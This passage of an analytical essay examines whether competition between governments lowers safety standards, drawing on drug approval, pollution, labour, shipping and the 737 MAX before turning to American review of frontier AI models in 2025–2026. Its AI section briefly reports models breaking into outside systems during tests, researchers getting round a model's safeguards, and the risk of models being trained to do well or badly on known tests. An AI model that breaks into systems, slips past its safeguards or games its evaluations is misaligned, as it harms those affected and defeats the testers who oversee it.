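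The 69% is hard to judge because the study has no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety*, 71 of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, an older and more mixed set, had a major safety action, a category that leaves out routine label changes. Two of the 52 drugs in the cancer study were withdrawn (3.8%), about the same rate that GAO found for all new drugs. Mooghali and colleagues also found that the FDA took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, compared with 24 of the other 39. A high rate of warnings can therefore be a sign of good monitoring, since closer study finds more problems.

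*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) compared antibody drugs that received accelerated approval with those that did not, 83 in total, and the results were mixed. Drugs with accelerated approval had later safety warnings more often (63% against 34%), but boxed warnings were not significantly linked to accelerated approval or to the length of review. The study left out three antibodies that companies had already withdrawn for safety reasons, although these are the most relevant cases.

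The greater harm from accelerated approval may be that patients take drugs that don't work, which counts of side effects don't measure. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 American accelerated approvals that rested on trials with no control group. By August 2025, the FDA had converted 71 to regular approval, 67 were still awaiting confirmation and 23 had been withdrawn, some because the benefit never materialised. Withdrawals made up about one in four of the cases with a final outcome.

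### The drug lag

Long before PDUFA, critics complained that American regulation kept new medicines from patients for too long. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. New medicines then tended to reach Europe first, a delay critics called the drug lag. Olson's 2013 study cites average delays of 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, 3.2 for heart drugs and 2.9 for cancer drugs. In 1979 a writer in *Regulation*, a magazine whose archive the Cato Institute now hosts, blamed the lag largely on American drug regulation and said it had been getting worse since the late 1960s.

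Part of the explanation was political. Econlib quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complaining that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals. Staff who approved a controversial drug could expect an investigation. Grabowski and Wang make the same point about incentives, noting that patients harmed by a bad drug are visible, while those who die waiting for a good one usually aren't.

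Critics compared the United States with other countries, but this was hardly a race. Their main grievance was that sick Americans couldn't get medicines that Europeans already had, and they had complained for more than 20 years before Congress passed PDUFA. In the 1980s AIDS activists began demanding faster access to treatment, and Grabowski and Wang describe how they pushed the FDA into its first expedited programmes. Public Citizen emphasises heavy lobbying by drug companies. Activists and companies could both use the lag as a persuasive benchmark, but their pressure at home probably mattered more than rivalry with Europe.

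After PDUFA, the lag largely disappeared. According to Grabowski and Wang's figures, cited by Olson, the number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Zuabi, Patel and Langdorf (2016), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, report that the FDA's average review had become 174 days shorter than Europe's.

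The lag had one advantage, though, because American regulators could see how a drug affected Europeans who took it first. Olson (2013) and Grabowski and Wang both found that drugs with more time on foreign markets had fewer reported reactions after they reached the United States. Americans lost some of this information when the lag ended. But someone has to take a new drug first, and as more drugs launched first in the United States, part of the risk moved from European patients to American ones. European patients probably became safer, so this is a poor example of a race to the bottom. Olson also found, to her surprise, that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad, perhaps because companies took their strongest applications to American regulators.

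China now has its own drug lag. Du and colleagues found that cancer drugs with early approval in both the United States and China reached China significantly later, and they recommend that China learn from the American experience with early approval, including its mistakes.

### The Covid vaccines

In 2020 governments competed openly to be first with a Covid-19 vaccine, and Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V after the first satellite. It registered the vaccine on 11 August, after testing it on 76 people and before the large trial had begun. That trial, of about 20,000 people, later found the vaccine 91.6% effective, but nobody could have known this when Russia registered it.

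In the United States, by contrast, the FDA told vaccine makers in October that it wanted at least half of the people in a trial to have been followed for two months after their last dose. The White House had held up this guidance for weeks, and President Trump called it a political hit job because it ruled out a vaccine before the November election. Because of the rule, Pfizer waited until its trial had enough safety data and applied on 20 November. Companies had their own reasons to accept the delay. They feared that people would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed, so in September nine of them had publicly promised not to seek approval without evidence from large trials.

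Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, the United States on 11 December and the European Union on 21 December. British ministers boasted about coming first, but their regulator relied on the same trial of about 44,000 people, with no shorter follow-up, and had been reviewing the data as they arrived. The FDA reanalysed the company's raw data and held a public meeting of outside advisers. On the day of the American decision, the White House chief of staff reportedly told the head of the FDA to authorise the vaccine by that night or resign, though the FDA's head disputed this account. If the account is true, the pressure probably brought the authorisation forward by a few hours.

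The desire to be first led Russia to skip the most important step, while in Britain and the United States it seems to have brought approval forward by days at most. Even there, rivalry is hard to separate from other motives, because thousands of people were dying every day and Trump wanted a vaccine before an election.

Reviewers would not have found the rarest side effects by spending longer on the same trials, because the trial data did not show them. Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and blood clots after Johnson & Johnson's, became apparent only when millions of people had been vaccinated. Grabowski and Wang note that ordinary drug trials also tend to miss reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

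### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster route for drugs that serve "national priorities". A company with a voucher for this route sends in its manufacturing data and draft label early. The FDA then aims to decide within one or two months of the final application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. Specialists from across the agency discuss the drug at a one-day meeting as part of this review.

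The original criteria were responding to a health crisis, delivering innovative cures, meeting unmet public health needs and increasing domestic drug manufacturing "as a national security issue". None mentions China. The manufacturing criterion comes closest, because the United States depends on China and India for many drug ingredients, but that worry is about supplies being cut off, not about China approving or inventing drugs faster.

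The Covid authorisations show that the FDA can do a serious review in three weeks when it puts enough people on it. PDUFA's deadlines came with extra staff, but the vouchers came a few months after the government announced plans to cut 3,500 FDA jobs. The government said it would spare drug reviewers.

The FDA named the first nine recipients in October 2025 and announced the first approval that December, for the antibiotic Augmentin XR. The agency had originally approved the drug in 2002, and a company now wanted to make it in the United States, so this approval did little to test rapid review. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed decisions on two other drugs in the programme after its scientists raised concerns about safety and effectiveness. In those cases, at least, reviewers could still delay a drug that the government had called a national priority.

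## What happens to standards when governments compete

Drug regulators have rarely loosened their reviews because another country had loosened its own, so the history of drug regulation can't show how governments respond to one another. Researchers have studied those responses mainly in pollution control and labour rights, where firms can threaten to move somewhere with laxer rules.

A recession could lower standards in several places at once, so a simultaneous fall doesn't prove a race to the bottom. Researchers therefore look for a one-sided response. Suppose a state inspects 100 factories a year. In a race to the bottom, it cuts its inspections if competing states cut theirs to 80, but stays at 100 if they go up to 120, which gives it the advantage of lighter inspection. A state that follows its competitors in both directions is reacting to them, but it isn't racing to the bottom.

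### American states and pollution

Federal law sets many American pollution standards, but the states do much of the enforcement. A state that wants to attract a factory can therefore inspect less often without changing any law.

In the 1990s the law professor Kirsten Engel surveyed state environmental officials, legislators, economic development officials, chambers of commerce and citizens' groups. *Facts Are Stubborn Things* (Saleska and Engel, 1998) reports that a substantial minority of states had at some point relaxed their standards because they worried about where industry would locate. Yet studies of where firms build plants found that environmental rules made little difference. One estimated that a state moving from the national average to the strictest third on particulates (soot and dust) would lose at most 3.3% of its new plants, compared with 30% to 40% for a change of the same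 size in union membership.

Engel concluded that these states had given up environmental quality for nothing. Revesz, who defends competition between states, replied that their standards might have been too strict to begin with. Saleska and Engel tested his reply by scoring each state on twelve questions about whether its regulators knew of rules that it had relaxed, dropped or not enforced for fear of losing industry. States whose water officials reported more of this behaviour had worse water (a correlation of −0.5), but there was no significant link for air quality. If Revesz was right, the states that competed hardest should have had stronger economies. No measure of economic growth was significantly better in the more competitive states, and two were significantly worse.

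The scores rest on what at most four officials per state remembered, and slow growth may have made some states readier to compete. Still, the survey shows that officials can act on a threat that is mostly imaginary. Saleska and Engel suggest that lax rules may suit the officials who set them even when they don't suit the state. Voters can easily blame an official for losing a factory, but nobody can tell whether a factory that came would have come without the lax rules. A later survey of state environmental managers, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, also found them sensitive to how their decisions affected industry.

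Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tracked how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste law from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom requires.

*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) describes opposite findings by other researchers. Neal Woods found that states eased their enforcement of mining rules when they were stricter than their competitors, but did not tighten it when they were laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet, who measured manufacturers' spending on pollution control, found that states raised their standards to follow stricter competitors but ignored laxer ones. Konisky suspected that the average hid some vulnerable states, so he tested whether states with small, slow-growing,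 mobile or polluting industries responded more. Only the size of a state's economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest.

The most recent evidence favours the pessimists. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and found the one-sided pattern in both. In mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. The result deserves some weight because the study covers a longer period than Konisky's earlier one and goes against what he found there.

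Competition has affected written law too. Many US states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from regulating emissions more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that these laws spread through competition, both between neighbouring states and among states with similar economies. The laws don't necessarily weaken existing standards, but they prevent stricter new ones.

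### Environmental limits in Europe

Competition between countries looks less harmful, at least to standards as written. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, tracked 17 environmental limits in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Governments changed these limits 918 times, and 865 of the changes tightened a limit or introduced one.

| Type of limit | Changes | Loosened |
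|---|---|---|
| Products, such as petrol and cars | 569 | 19 (3%) |
| Production processes, such as factory discharges | 253 | 24 (9%) |
| Little effect on trade, such as recycling targets | 96 | 10 (10%) |

Governments loosened process limits more often than product limits, and 16 of the 19 loosened product limits were only changes in how countries measured car exhaust. The theory of the California effect would suggest this difference. But governments loosened limits with little effect on trade as often as process limits, so competition is a poor explanation for it.

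Competition doesn't explain most of the tightening either. Countries that traded more were no more likely to tighten their limits, and Holzinger and other colleagues had already found that trade could not explain why these countries' policies were becoming more alike. European Union membership did make tightening more likely. Holzinger and Sommerer think governments avoided competition by agreeing on common limits, which they call a "race to Brussels". A common limit works like a cartel, since every firm bears the cost and none can undercut the others. Countries with strict rules also gain when other countries have to adopt rules that the strict countries' firms already meet.

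This is good evidence that a shared minimum can hold, but the European Union can make binding law for its members, and no comparable body covers both the United States and China. The figures also cover only written limits. Several Eastern European countries had extremely strict limits, partly for their reputation, but did not implement them. When they replaced these with realistic limits in the 1990s, the change counted as loosening, even though the old limits had not protected anyone.

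### Union rights

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country tended to cut its labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, argue that earlier studies of this kind concluded too quickly that there was a race. If countries copy one another's improvements as well as their cuts, their standards will move together without a race to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore looked only at years in which union rights had got worse among a country's competitors. They treated countries that exported similar products as close competitors, and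 gave more weight to those that exported a lot of them. China, for example, would get more weight as a competitor of Cambodia than Cambodia would as a competitor of China.

The study used two datasets, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other covering 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A clearly positive estimate would have indicated a race to the bottom, but the estimates were 0.004 (standard error 0.025) and −0.025 (standard error 0.060), neither detectably different from zero. The study also tested for "regulatory chill", in which competition stops governments from improving standards but doesn't make them cut any. If chill was common, countries should have improved union rights after their competitors did, but there was no sign of this.

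The two studies can both be right, because they examine different kinds of competition. Davies and Vadlamannati studied how countries attract foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied how they compete for export markets. A government may give way to a company that threatens to build its factory elsewhere, yet do nothing when a foreign exporter undercuts its firms. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's 2022 study is more careful about direction, but it leaves the question of investment open.

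### Why governments compete less than expected

In *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (2004), Radaelli argued that little regulatory competition was taking place, so it made no sense to argue about where the race would end. Governments rarely kept cutting standards for long, and firms rarely moved because of one rule. A company choosing a location has to compare whole packages of taxes, public services, courts and enforcement, which takes a lot of information. It may also depend on banks, suppliers and training schemes that exist only in its home country.

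Radaelli cites a study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany that found minimal evidence of competition between national rules, even within the European single market. That market should have been an ideal place for such competition, because a firm that meets the rules of one member state can often sell in the others. Moving also doesn't free a firm from every rule. Competition law, like a review tied to the sale of AI models, applies within a country wherever the company has its headquarters.

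Radaelli also objects to the words "top" and "bottom", because governments disagree about what a good rule is. Chinese officials might regard a review without political content checks as lax, while many Europeans would consider it an improvement. This is less of a problem for dangers that everyone wants to avoid, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons.

### Flags of convenience

Most of Radaelli's reasons don't apply to shipping, because a shipowner can move a ship to another country's register by filling in forms. Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for making it meet safety rules. Some countries register any owner's ships for a fee, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". Panama began to attract American owners in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its register in the late 1940s. Together with the Marshall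 Islands, they now register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. Owners also save on taxes and wages, so only part of this growth reflects lighter safety rules.

Panama and Liberia ratified the main international safety conventions, so their written standards were similar to other countries', but their enforcement was weak. A register that earns fees from shipowners has little reason to enforce the rules strictly against them. Many flag states also leave ship surveys to private classification societies, which the shipowner pays.

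In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France had to clean its beaches, although Liberia had collected the ship's registration fees. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, each aiming to check a quarter of those that called. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. The group later began ranking flags on white, grey and black lists according to their ships' records. Ships with a good flag face fewer inspections, so a register can now attract owners by keeping a good record. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both spent years on the white list.

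The inspections worked because shipowners wanted to trade with Europe and had to enter its ports to do so. They have much less effect on ships that stay away. Since 2022, many tankers carrying Russian oil in defiance of sanctions have moved to obscure registers or sailed under false flags, and they avoid the ports most likely to detain them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners need official approval before they can carry passengers, so they are a closer comparison for AI review than factories or ships. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new designs in the United States, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

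Boeing was under pressure from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, which would have taken years longer than updating the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. It also ordered 200 jets from Boeing, including 100 of a 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing launched that plane, the 737 MAX, the following month. To compete on cost, Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per plane if those pilots needed the training.

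Boeing was behind, which a recent experiment suggests is the most dangerous position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits what Boeing did after 2010, although playing a game is very different from running an aircraft programme.

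The larger engines changed how the 737 handled, and in some steep manoeuvres its nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

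#### What the FAA had delegated

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check some of their own companies' work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed these employees itself. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

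An international team of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as a complete function. FAA staff knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the first crash, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the bad calibration of that sensor's replacement, and the absence of MCAS from pilots' manuals.

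The Democratic majority on a US House committee put more emphasis on competition from Airbus. In a September 2020 report, it blamed financial pressure to compete with the A320neo as well as excessive delegation. The report described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault of this kind and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

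A committee appointed by the transport secretary defended the system, concluding in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was effective. The FAA could have followed its procedures and still not learned what it needed to know. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed.

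The FAA also failed to act on what it did know. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

#### Foreign regulators stop relying on the FAA

Regulators elsewhere had accepted most of the FAA's work on the 737 MAX with limited checks of their own. After the second crash, they stopped waiting for the FAA to act. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the European Union the next day and the United States on 13 March. The European regulator then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed parts of the design beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. It cleared the plane in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Europe and Canada also let pilots silence a false stall warning, which the FAA had not. Chinese airlines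 did not resume flying passengers on the plane until January 2023.

Foreign review can serve commercial interests as well as safety. Airbus is based in Europe, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. The European delay was short and came with specific technical demands, so protectionism seems an unlikely motive, but the Chinese delay is harder to interpret.

#### Rivalry or delegation

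Rivalry explains Boeing's schedule and its determination to avoid simulator training. The company would have wanted both even if FAA engineers had done every check. Delegation helps explain why nobody stopped Boeing, because many of the people checking the plane were its own employees.

Delegation alone doesn't explain what happened. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and European regulators also rely heavily on Airbus's own engineers. More FAA staff might not have found the problem either, since Boeing withheld information about it, but staff who had examined the system themselves would have been harder to mislead. Without the A320neo, Boeing might have built a different plane or built this one more slowly. The FAA would also have had a better chance of catching the flaw if it had delegated less. There isn't enough evidence to divide the blame more precisely.

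The rivalry was also between two companies. None of the investigations attributes the failure to the United States lowering its standards because Europe had lowered its own. But competition between countries did affect the rules on delegation. Manufacturers argued that faster certification would help American companies compete abroad, and in October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. The law came too late to affect the design of the 737 MAX. Congress tightened control of delegation in December 2020.

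### What decides the direction

Competition reduced enforcement in American mining but raised standards at some shipping registers, so its effect depends more on the conditions than on any general tendency. Five conditions stand out in these cases, and they don't all suggest the same outcome for AI.

The pressure on standards depends partly on how easily firms can move and how many alternatives they have. Shipowners could leave easily, but most factories couldn't. The political scientist Kathryn Harrison, as summarised by Konisky, argues that a threat to leave works only if it is credible, the departure would hurt, and the government could give in without losing too much support. In a model by Im and McLaren (2021), competition for multinationals drives bargaining rights towards zero when there are many similar host countries, because almost every firm will avoid a country that gives workers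 even a slightly better deal.

Abiri notes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. Few countries have the chips, electricity and researchers that a frontier developer needs, so a developer's threat to move is weaker than a shipowner's. The threat is more credible against rules about training than against a review tied to sale, since a company can build its next data centre abroad. How credible it becomes will depend on how many countries acquire very large data centres, which is uncertain.

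A strict regulator has more power over companies that need access to its market. Boeing could not ignore the European regulator, because it needed European airlines. American AI developers want European customers too, which gives Europe some power over them, but how much depends on the delay they will tolerate. A developer may decide that a smaller market isn't worth a delay, and Anthropic launched a model in September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's testers. A Chinese company that publishes its model for anyone to download doesn't need to enter a foreign market for people there to use it.

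The effect of competition on standards depends partly on whether buyers can see quality. Passengers couldn't inspect MCAS, and airlines learned how dangerous it was only from the crashes. The lists of good and bad flags gave shipping companies' customers information they could not have gathered themselves. Buyers of AI can't see most of its dangerous abilities either. Published test results could change this, though it is uncertain whether buyers would pay for safety that mainly protects other people.

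Harm that crosses borders can make one government too lax and others stricter. Liberia had little reason to prevent its ships from spilling oil in France, but France had a strong reason to inspect them. Harm from frontier AI can clearly cross borders too, but it is much less certain that other governments can prevent it. France can detain a tanker before it sails again, but banning a model in France would not protect French hospitals from a hacker who uses it abroad.

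The effect of competition on standards depends partly on whether outsiders can see enforcement. Davies and Vadlamannati found more competition in how standards were enforced than in the laws themselves. Eastern European governments kept strict limits that they didn't apply, and Liberia's written rules did not protect the Breton coast. AI review is unusually vulnerable to this, because a government under competitive pressure could cut the testing and keep the review in name, as in the National Model Review example. It is uncertain whether any government has done so, since governments and developers seldom publish how long testers get or what they can examine.

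## How the China argument has shaped American review of AI models

American officials have cited the race with China at almost every step of AI policy since January 2025, so their speeches alone can't show what the argument changed. A more useful question is what the government would probably have done at each step if China had no AI industry.

### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report their training runs to the government and share their safety test results. It did not let officials delay a release. Few models, if any, had passed the threshold when President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

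Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's AI order by arguing that China would not restrain its own companies. But Trump had already promised the repeal during his campaign, when he complained that the order "hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress. He revoked it in the same document as dozens of other Biden orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI. He would almost certainly have repealed it even without any rivalry with China.

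Government testing continued. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the tests.

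In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. In his announcement, quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, and quotes a statement crediting this continuity to bipartisan support for American leadership in AI.

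Rivalry also gave CAISI the job of testing Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. This work probably helped the institution, which Biden had created, survive under Trump. In May 2026 CAISI signed further testing agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

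In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and let only selected partners use it. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. The White House then began planning an order on AI and cybersecurity.

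Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model had strong enough cyber abilities to count as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and its partners could use their early access to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered the draft about as mild as a serious government response could be.

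The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Sacks had phoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he reportedly passed on industry concerns that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but not what either told him.

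People around Trump were divided over the order. Bessent and others reportedly wanted him to sign it. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had asked for mandatory testing, which went much further than the draft.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. The main known change cut the window from 90 days to 30. The clause against licensing was already in the May draft, so it was not a concession to the critics who got the ceremony cancelled. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

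Thirty days is fairly long for AI testing. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the European code of practice treats as appropriate, and the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had only about a week. But 30 days is a maximum, so a three-day test would also comply.

The wait before public release could be longer than 30 days, because the 30-day window ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that the order also sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for the government's advice on which partners should receive it.

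The review's scope is narrow. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models are covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary cyber skills would not be covered. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in designing the process. The May draft also put the NSA in charge of the test, so the dispute over China doesn't explain this choice.

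### Why the window shrank

The cut from a 90-day window to a 30-day one is the clearest American case of the speed argument affecting review. When Trump cancelled the signing, he cited the lead over China as his reason, and the change he later accepted fits that concern. Sacks then called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

A source told Axios, however, that the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation". That fits the cancellation, but it doesn't easily explain why he signed nearly the same text 12 days later. Perhaps Bessent and his allies changed his mind, or he disliked the length of the window more than the idea of review.

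Company interests explain the shorter window about as well as competition with China does. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* says industry representatives had argued that the 90-day window would slow product releases. They would have had reason to argue this even without a foreign competitor, because a developer that joins a voluntary review may release its model later than an American rival that doesn't.

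There was also a practical objection to a 90-day review. Chilson pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies had released six models. If a developer finished a new model every 60 days, each model would still be under review when the next was ready, so the government would often have to test two models from the same company at once. A 30-day review would end a month before the next model arrived. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, also doubted that CAISI had the resources to review all the models that might be waiting.

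Some people in the industry objected to other parts of the draft, asking why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing security weaknesses and whether a developer could let allied governments test a model during the 90 days. The signed order kept the Treasury's role, so that objection was evidently not decisive.

The China argument probably helped shorten the window, and it may have been the main reason for the cancellation. But companies wanted a shorter window anyway, and the practical case against 90 days was good enough that the number might have been dropped even if nobody had mentioned China. Nobody had ever carried out a review under the 90-day proposal, so the cut doesn't show that testing became shorter.

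The argument also had limits. For several days Trump appeared to have dropped the order altogether, but he then signed one that extended the pre-release testing CAISI already did by agreement with developers and gave the NSA a formal role in it.

### Two companies' models held back

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) traces the decision to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to Bessent, and Lutnick's letter followed within a day.

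Anthropic responded by taking both models offline worldwide for 18 days. The government would hardly have risked losing access to two of the most capable American models if preserving the lead over China had been its overriding concern.

International rivalry may still have encouraged stricter control. Export controls exist largely to keep useful technology away from hostile countries, and the licence requirement concerned foreigners. An official who fears China can therefore want both a short review, so that American models come out sooner, and tight restrictions on any model that China might misuse.

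Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible explanation. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity was a factor. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so hostility towards Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

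OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited preview, which he called "bad news", and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

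These cases show that the government had more power to act than its written rules suggested, but they are weaker evidence of a rigorous review. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and Rasser says it is unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's finding. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards only after the company had released the model and withdrawn it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

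The legal basis for the June controls is also uncertain. Under American "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. But when a foreign user sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. If a court agreed, in this case or a later one, the government would lose its strongest means of stopping a release.

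### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that large companies had read the rules in a preview that open-source developers had largely missed.

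Some secrecy makes sense, because if the exact questions in a cyber test were public, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments could learn which weaknesses worried American agencies. But the order classified only the process for testing cyber abilities. It did not require secrecy about which companies may take part, how long a test should last or what happens when a model does badly.

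In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also don't know how long the tests last, so they can't tell whether fear of China has shortened them.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he now prefers for AI. It followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that each company should have:

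- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord could extend review to training. But it creates no legal requirement, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

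Competition with China may be one reason Trump preferred a voluntary accord to binding regulation. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race and intends to win it. But Trump had opposed AI regulation for years, and companies generally prefer to enforce their own rules, so he would probably have wanted a similar accord even without a foreign rival.

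### CAISI and the White House

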